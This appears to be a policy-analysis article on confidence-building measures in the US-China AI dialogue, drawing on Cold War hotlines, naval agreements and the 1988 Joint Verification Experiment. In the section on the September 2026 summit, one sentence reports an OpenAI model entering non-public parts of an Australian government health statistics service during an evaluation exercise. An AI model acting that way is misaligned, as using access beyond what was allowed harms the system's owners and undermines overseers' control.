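# Confidence-building measures in the US-China AI dialogue: sharing information on risks and assessment methods

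## Confidence-building measures, and the US-China AI talks since 2023

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's actions and intentions easier to understand without limiting its forces or technology. The term entered diplomacy in Europe in the 1970s, when the Western and Soviet blocs began telling each other about large military manoeuvres. Since 2023 the United States and China have tried, with one long gap, to do something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 they agreed to hold a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to open a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. They have no agreement limiting what either country may build.

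### How confidence-building measures work

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) address a problem that arises between rivals even when neither wants a fight. When one government sees another buy missiles, move troops or train a powerful AI system, it cannot tell whether the purpose is attack or defence. If it prepares for the worst as a precaution, the other government cannot tell what those preparations are for either and responds in kind, so each provokes the hostility it feared. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. This uncertainty is more dangerous in a crisis, when officials may have only hours to decide whether a malfunction was an accident or an attack.

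Most CBMs, and most proposals for the AI talks, belong to one of four kinds:

- Exchange of information. Two neighbouring armies give each other a yearly list of the units they keep near the border.
- Communication links. Two defence ministries staff a telephone line day and night, so that an officer can ask about a strange radar track before reacting to it.
- Notification. A government announces a missile test some days before the launch, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack.
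- Declared restraint. A nuclear-armed state announces that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

Notification is a separate kind of confidence-building measure from a telephone line, because a line doesn't oblige anyone to call. Notification needs a rule about which events a government must report and how soon. In particular, it needs a notification threshold, the agreed size or seriousness above which failing to report an event breaks the understanding.

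People often confuse CBMs with arms control and verification. Suppose two neighbours each keep 500 tanks near a common border. Telling each other how many tanks they have there is a CBM. Signing a treaty that caps the number at 300 is arms control, which sets negotiated limits on what each side may build, hold or use. Counting the other side's tanks is verification, which checks whether a statement or commitment is true, either by a state's own means, such as satellites, or by agreed inspection. Declared restraint is the CBM closest to arms control, but the state that makes the declaration gives up no weapon and can change its mind without breaking a treaty.

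Governments give up little by agreeing to CBMs, which leave their forces untouched, and critics usually object to them for the same reason. A government planning a surprise attack has every reason to send reassuring notices first, and without verification the recipient depends on the sender's honesty. The usual reply is that lying is risky, because intelligence services may expose a false notice and a sudden change stands out against years of accurate ones. This reply is weaker when the recipient can observe rather little for itself, as is the case with AI.

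### The vocabulary of the AI talks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer often keeps it on its own servers and sells access, so the company can monitor how customers use it and end their access. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and the developer cannot withdraw them. Chinese companies release many of their leading models this way. A measure that relies on companies controlling access would therefore fit the American industry better than the Chinese one.

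An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might ask whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, or whether it stops when a person orders it to. Evaluations matter to diplomats because satellite images can't show a model's abilities. A government worried about a rival's model has to test the model, if it can get access, or read the rival's report and judge its methods.

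Diplomats also sort meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between officials, and Track 2 talks are between outside experts only. Track 1.5 talks include both, which lets officials listen to ideas without committing their governments. One such meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted about 40 people from government departments, think tanks, universities and business. The participants called for cooperation in six fields, including AI, healthcare and food security. At the broader meetings on these tracks, AI is typically one of several topics, and participants do not get as far as discussing test results.

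### From Woodside to the lapse, 2023 to 2025

The official talks go back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai traces all later developments in the dialogue to that meeting.

Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government published its own summary, with no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article that reviews the history, found no cooperation project or new rules in the public record, and compared the meeting to setting up the table. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but each side also raised complaints. The American side objected to misuse of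 AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, including export controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, which the United States did not endorse.

Accounts of the Geneva meeting differ even on its subject. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting focused on military applications, with mismatched delegations, while Fudan University describes discussions of AI risks and global governance mechanisms. Both may be right if the talks covered several topics. But the meeting was meant to make intentions clearer, and it is a poor sign that outsiders on the two sides disagree about what the officials discussed. The public evidence indicates that the delegations exchanged positions. Nothing published suggests that either side shared information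 about its models or how it tests them.

Biden and Xi affirmed at their last meeting as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had agreed in principle on a second round of AI talks, but the talks lapsed. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and Geopolitechs judged his administration lukewarm about reviving them. Its dealings with China on AI centred on chips and computing power. The next official session on AI took place 28 months after the one in Geneva.

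### Claude Mythos Preview and the Beijing summit

The spur to resume the talks came in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, restricted access to its new Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to break into computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software.

A month after the restriction, Trump travelled to Beijing. QOSHE's *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (2026), a repost of an article from The Hill, reported on the eve of the visit that Mythos and similar models were forcing the White House to rethink an AI policy built on innovation and staying ahead of China. In a CNBC interview quoted by Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Mythos as a "step function jump" in ability, predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google, and then said that the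 two "AI superpowers" were going to start talking. He said the aim was a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

It is a sensible place for rivals to begin, because a criminal gang with a model that can break into banks and power grids threatens both governments, and neither has to trust the other's intentions to want it stopped. Still, Mythos was probably not the only cause. Bessent also said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). The summit also had a broader purpose. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and a dialogue on AI fits that aim whatever any particular model can do.

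The official record from May is Chinese and contains little detail. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. His full answer, published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), was two sentences long and did not give a date or agenda for the dialogue or name a responsible agency. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs, and American confirmation came only through interviews. Trump was equivocal, telling Fox News that it was hard to talk of guardrails "when we are competing with each other" and, a moment later, that he wanted some.

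### New York and Washington, September 2026

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of 21 July that officials would hold the planned talks in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, and that these would be the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

They met in New York on Sunday 20 September as part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single closing sentence. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that the two teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described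 the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, which was in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that He Lifeng and Bessent led the AI dialogue for their respective countries.

The numbering of the talks in the documents can be confusing. The 2024 Geneva meeting was the first government dialogue on AI, but the commerce ministry also called the 2026 New York meeting a "first dialogue" because it was counting within the trade mechanism. When the two governments referred a few days later to the "next" exchange, they were presumably counting from New York.

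Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on Friday, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are almost parallel.

| Point | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
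| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two names refer to the same talks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", and that the White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. The difference is usually only a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble in a working session because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something narrower,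 a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether an "SI incident" includes a failure of an ordinary commercial model, while an American official who uses SI for the whole technology would take for granted that it does.

A meeting in October would have satisfied the White House's "by" but not the Chinese "in". The State Council named a month, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch of the same day, repeated it but replaced "exchange" with "round". A "round" suggests talks between delegations, whereas an "exchange" could be an informal conversation between presidents.

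The two texts agree on substance, partly because they contain so little. Both governments promised to exchange views, which doesn't commit either to share information, and both left the incident channel to be established later. Neither passage defines an incident. Officials may have in mind events like one that OpenAI disclosed from that June, when one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The September texts leave open whether one government should call the other about an event of that size. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit. Analysts nonetheless valued the working groups the summit created as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

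### What each side expected of November

On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an unofficial preview of the next round, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in the November AI dialogue"). It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time in September had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article names three directions. The first is a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, beginning with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the direction of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. The second is a set of rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report. The third is a wider discussion of AI governance, in which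 China participates fully and more countries are heard. The article is useful evidence of what people near the talks were thinking, but it is not an agenda, and no named Chinese government official has endorsed it.

Officials said less on the record. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

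The fullest public statement of what either government wants came from Bessent, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, summarises the speech. Bessent expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He confirmed the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide.

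All four kinds of CBM are present in that speech, at least in early form. Sharing testing methods is an exchange of information, and the alert channel combines a communication link with notification. Human command of the technology could become a declared restraint if the two governments stated it as a commitment. The speech also went further than anything Bessent had said in May, when he spoke in Beijing of keeping models away from third parties. In November he also discussed how each country tests its own models before release, which directly concerns the work of American and Chinese companies.

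Beijing's view of that list is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not include the specific areas Bessent had named. There is still some overlap. Yuyuan Tantian's grading of risks would need agreed tests, because grading a danger requires measuring it. The pre-release part of the list also found support in the Chinese press, in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"). Abiri argued that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. This goes further than Bessent's offer to exchange best practices, which developers would be free to ignore. A common requirement would be a step towards negotiated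 limits.

### Shenzhen, and the missing session

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, a Xinhua report reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. A day later, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI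 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

The presidents discussed AI in November, but as of 5 December 2026 no public record shows that a working session of the AI dialogue took place that month. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Published accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation between the leaders and mention no meeting of AI delegations. On 24 November, after the summit, Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

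The public silence is weak evidence of what happened. Officials may have met privately in the margins of the summit. Either government may count the presidents' own conversation as the promised "exchange", which the September wording would allow. The session may also have been postponed. In each case, anyone preparing for the talks has no published agenda, no list of participants and no agreed result from November to build on.

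Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting this year. AI will have to compete with trade for their attention. According to AsiaOne, the presidents also have to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports on each side and the future of the tariff truce. Both issues belong to the same trade mechanism in which He and Bessent opened the AI talks in September.

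## US-Soviet and European precedents

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tried all four kinds of CBM, often while both were adding to their arsenals. Some were as simple as a teletype line between the two capitals. The most demanding came in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site because their governments could not agree on how to measure one from a distance. These joint measurements are the closest precedent for two rivals comparing their tests of AI models.

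### Direct lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. On 20 June 1963, their governments signed an agreement on a direct link, soon known as the hotline. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward". The link was a teletype circuit because officials thought written messages were harder to misunderstand than spoken ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators wanted to reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

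The hotline was most useful when one side could see what the other was doing but not why. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the carrier aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war. The hotline was less useful in December 1979, when Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter did not believe him.

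The hotline between heads of government was impractical for routine notices. In September 1987 the two countries agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers are staffed around the clock and send each other standard messages about missile launches and other notifiable events. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep sending launch notices under a separate 1988 agreement.

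### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed one another at close range. Ships bumped, and aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It requires captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and keep a safe distance when watching its ships. The agreement does not limit the size of either navy, and their ships may still follow each other around the world.

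The most durable feature of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) is a yearly meeting at which naval officers review the past year's incidents. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Pentagon hesitated to send a delegation to the 1980 review in Moscow. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded officials to send one. He argued that the Soviets could treat a refusal as a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about Soviet conduct. The Americans attended, declined the lavish entertainment, and raised an incident involving the landing ship *Harlan County*.

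The two navies still held the review in June 2016, when Russian aircraft were flying close to American ships. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said the US side used the meeting to explain that flying so close makes a collision more likely (Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016)).

The agreement has gaps. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The collisions resulted from a dispute between the two governments about the law of the sea, not from either crew misreading the other, and the navies' rules could not settle that dispute.

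### From voluntary notice to inspection

Under an agreement of September 1971, Washington and Moscow must warn each other at once of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The government holding the information therefore has to decide, under pressure, whether its own accident is dangerous enough to report.

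The European measures set numerical thresholds instead. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The promise was political rather than legal, and the Act provided no means of checking compliance. The Western allies had political as well as military aims. A paper published by the Bulgarian Foreign Ministry lists an "antidote to Soviet propaganda" and more independence for Eastern European countries among the political ones.

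A promise without checks proved weak in September 1981, when the Soviet Union held a very large exercise, Zapad-81, during the political crisis in neighbouring Poland. The Soviet Union gave notice but left out the number of troops. The United States later called this omission a violation, but it had no right to send inspectors.

Negotiators met in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986 to write stronger rules. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* gives the terms of both agreements.

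| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | All of it west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Advance forecasts | None | Yearly calendar; one year's notice above 40,000 troops, two years' above 75,000 |
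| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |

The inspection rules set short deadlines. According to the text in CVCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (2012), a government that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection of a specific area, giving its reasons. The other government had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request, even if it disputed the reasons. The inspectors then had 48 hours to finish. The rules also limited the burden on each country, which had to accept no more than three inspections a year, and no more than one from the same state, and could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987.

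The Stockholm Document of 1986 came eleven years after the Helsinki Final Act. At follow-up meetings, governments could regularly compare what others had promised with what they had done, and the mandate for the Stockholm conference required verifiable measures. But the negotiators spent their first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt declarations, as Moscow preferred, or concrete measures. Agreement came within reach only in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept on-site inspection.

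### Measuring explosions together

A ban on nuclear tests needs a way of telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether this was possible. After seven weeks they agreed on a design for a worldwide network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to detect explosions down to about five kilotons, the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT.

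Their agreement soon broke down. Its seismic conclusions were based largely on a single underground test in Nevada, and further American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the scientists had assumed, so a network would confuse many more earthquakes with explosions. When the Americans brought the new data to the negotiations, the Soviet side suspected them of trying to reopen a settled question. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

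A slower effort began in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring. Its members, from both blocs and from neutral countries, agreed on what each station should record and how to report it. In late 1984, more than 30 countries tested the system by exchanging basic measurements of seismic events for two months. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings of the ground's motion, and a third, from 1995, became the starting point for the monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's work did not limit any country's nuclear tests, but treaty negotiators could build on the formats and procedures it had developed over two decades.

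### The Joint Verification Experiment

The 1988 experiment arose from a dispute about an existing limit on nuclear tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it, though each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit (Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*). American analysts estimated the power, or yield, of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union, and some estimates exceeded 150 kilotons.

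The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explained why seismic estimates of Soviet explosive yields could be wrong. Analysts had worked out the relation between seismic waves and yield mainly from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it strongly, so the same bomb produces a stronger seismic signal there and its yield can be overestimated.

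The error can be large because seismic magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield. The relation is roughly

m = a + 0.8 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the rock. Suppose the Soviet rock adds 0.3 to every reading. An analyst who uses the Nevada value of a will then overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful test of 100 kilotons will look like an unlawful one of about 240.

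Random error also means that a country testing repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit will have about half of its explosions measured above it. The Reagan administration had declared a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests above it. The overall pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance.

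Washington's preferred remedy was CORRTEX, a technique in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The cable had to lie within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface measure how fast it shortens. Analysts then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. Moscow preferred seismic measurement, which does not require foreigners near the bomb.

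The State Department expected CORRTEX to measure yields at the Soviet test site to within a factor of 1.3 in 95 percent of cases. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic methods could be about as accurate once scientists had calibrated the site by measuring explosions there whose yields they knew from another source.

Outside scientists had already shown that cooperation was possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began installing seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. The governments agreed in December 1987 to conduct their own experiment, and Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, described how it proceeded:

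1. In January 1988, 20 specialists from each country visited the other's test site to see how it conducted tests.
2. At the Moscow summit at the end of May, the governments signed an agreement on the experiment. With its annex it ran to 105 single-spaced pages.
3. On 28 June each side gave the other seismic records of five of its own past tests, along with their yields and details of the local geology.
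4. On 17 August the Americans exploded a device in Nevada. Both sides measured it, with cables in the hole that held the bomb and in a second hole nearby, and with their seismic stations.
5. On 30 August the delegations exchanged their data in Geneva.
6. On 14 September the Soviets exploded a device near Semipalatinsk, and the Americans took their turn as visitors.

The experiment had no independent measure of the true yield. The Soviet Union had suggested that each country supply the bomb for the other's site, so that the visitors would know its design and could compare their readings with the yield they expected, but each side exploded its own bomb. The two governments agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, so the reference value came from one of the methods they were testing.

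Both sides also had to protect their bomb designs, so visitors were meant to learn the yield of a test and as little else as possible. Chemical analysis of the debris can measure yield accurately, but it can also show how a bomb was made, so governments did not usually consider it for monitoring treaties. Cables posed a similar but smaller risk because they pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which carries information about the design. American engineers built the CORRTEX recorder not to capture that information. Lamb suggested Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block electrical signals, as an extra safeguard.

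The Nevada result was awkward for the United States. According to press reports cited by Lamb, the Americans expected a yield of about 140 kilotons, and their seismic network confirmed that figure. Their two CORRTEX cable readings came out slightly above 150 and slightly above 160. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 and CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department had claimed, two readings that high would occur only about once in 300 attempts. The White House nonetheless said in a statement of 14 September (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

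The governments accepted both methods in a new protocol of June 1990, which let each use cables or seismic stations on the other's territory to measure tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes its ratification to the success of the experiment.

However, inspectors had few explosions left to measure, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier and the United States stopped testing in 1992. The demand for better measurement had also helped delay ratification for years. Lamb doubted that enforcing a 150-kiloton limit required such precision, and warned that the public might come to expect it in any later agreement.

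The experiment also helped Soviet and American nuclear scientists get to know each other. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Participants tend to remember such projects warmly, but there is some evidence for his view, as weapons laboratories in the two countries worked together to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

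### Whether the measures reduced risk

Historians cannot count the wars that a confidence-building measure prevented, and even counts of naval incidents are hard to interpret. The Naval Historical Foundation's book review *Incidents at Sea* mentions more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies since 1972, or about seven a year up to 2016. The reviewer concludes that the 1972 agreement lessened tensions without eliminating them. But the figure cannot show a decline without a matching count for the years before 1972, and the number of incidents also depends on how many ships are at sea.

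Sceptics also object that governments adopt these measures when relations are already improving, so the measures get credit for a thaw that made them possible. The dates are consistent with this. The two navies signed their agreement at a summit that marked the high point of détente, the easing of tensions in the early 1970s. The Stockholm talks made little progress until after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Even the James Martin Center, in an admiring account of the 1988 experiment, calls it "a product of the thaw".

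The existing measures did not prevent alarm when relations were at their worst. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on heightened alert even though the hotline was working, and historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The Helsinki rules were of little help because they were based on the number of troops in the field, and the exercise mainly involved headquarters staff.

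Defenders of CBMs can reply that a thaw may explain why two navies first started meeting, but it cannot explain why they still met in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, or in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. In both years the officers had a practical reason to attend, since each side had complaints about the other's conduct and the review was the agreed place to make them.

The reply is persuasive for measures that working officers use regularly, but weaker for the larger claim that CBMs make war less likely. There is a good case that the Stockholm rules did. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that they reduced a remote but significant risk of surprise attack, since no state could mass troops for any purpose without facing prompt inspection. An attacker would have had to refuse inspectors openly, which would itself have been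 a warning. There is much less evidence from the Cold War that a CBM changed what either government wanted.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Several features of the 1988 experiment would suit AI talks. Two governments that disagree about a danger can examine the same object with their own instruments and compare results. They can begin with old cases, as the Americans and Soviets did when they exchanged records of past tests. They can also design the procedure so that the visitor learns the result without learning how to build what was tested. A yearly review like the naval one would also work for AI, because it needs only a few specialists with regular business to discuss.

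A model's ability to break into computers has no single true value, unlike the number of troops or tanks in an army or the yield of an explosion. The measured result depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra attempts or further training. Two careful teams can get different scores from the same model and both be right about what they measured. Governments would have to agree on the test conditions before they could meaningfully compare scores, much as seismologists had to allow for differences in rock when estimating the yield of explosions.

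The American and Soviet governments owned their bombs, test sites and ships, so an official who promised access could provide it. By contrast, private companies develop the leading American AI models, and companies also develop most of China's. If a diplomat offers to compare test results, those results may belong to a firm with trade secrets to protect from competitors, and the diplomat may need the firm's consent or a law that compels it to share them.

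The hotline also followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders. AI has had no equivalent crisis. The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 warned both governments of a danger, but a warning about one country's product is a weaker motive than a shared escape from war. Common interests can partly substitute for a shared crisis. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against using the 1972 US-Soviet agreement as a model for one with China, partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the oceans, while Washington and Beijing interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. For AI, the closest common interest is probably keeping dangerous models away from criminals.

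Remote monitoring of AI models would be much easier for the United States than for China. American seismologists could study Soviet explosions from abroad without permission, and American testers can study China's open-weight models in the same way. Chinese testers can usually reach the leading American models only through a paid service, if they have access at all. Neither government can see much of what the other's companies have not released. Exchanging test results would therefore give Beijing more new information about released models than it would give Washington, so American negotiators may ask for something in return.

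During the Cold War, technology changed slowly enough for diplomacy to keep up. Shock waves traveled through granite the same way in 1988 as in 1974, and the same type of cable could measure one large explosion after another. AI developers release new models every few months, and a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be too easy for all models next year. A 105-page agreement on how to test one model could be out of date before it was signed, so an agreement on how to revise tests would last longer.

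The Americans and Soviets also took their measurements for a specific purpose, to check whether each side was respecting the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests they had set in 1974. That limit determined how accurate the measurements had to be. The United States and China have no such limit for AI, so their experts could compare test results for years without knowing what score should worry either government.

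## The record of US-China hotlines, exchanges and pledges

By 2015 the United States and China had adopted versions of most of the confidence-building measures that Washington and Moscow used in the Cold War, including yearly naval talks, a telephone line between defence ministries and rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. These worked reasonably well in quiet years but badly in crises. The two countries also tried an exchange between nuclear weapons laboratories and a mutual pledge not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Both lapsed, but officials preparing the AI talks can learn more from these two efforts than from the military agreements, because both involved technical secrets and were hard to check.

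### Military agreements and the crises that tested them

In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The text reproduced by FAS provides for yearly meetings of two or three days, led by an admiral or general, with an agenda both sides must accept. Unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, it sets no rules for captains or pilots. Either government can end it on three months' notice (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998).

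The United States hoped to use the meetings to manage a legal dispute, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States considers this surveillance lawful and routinely conducts it.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach an official who could tell them about the crew. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States wrote in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. The 1998 agreement was of little use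 during this time because it provided for meetings but not urgent calls.

The two militaries returned to it afterwards, meeting in Shanghai in April 2002 for talks they described as "professional and cooperative", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002). That was only the third annual meeting in more than four years.

In February 2008 the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. In practice one ministry asks for a call and the other decides whether and when a senior official will take it. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had rung for hours in empty rooms.

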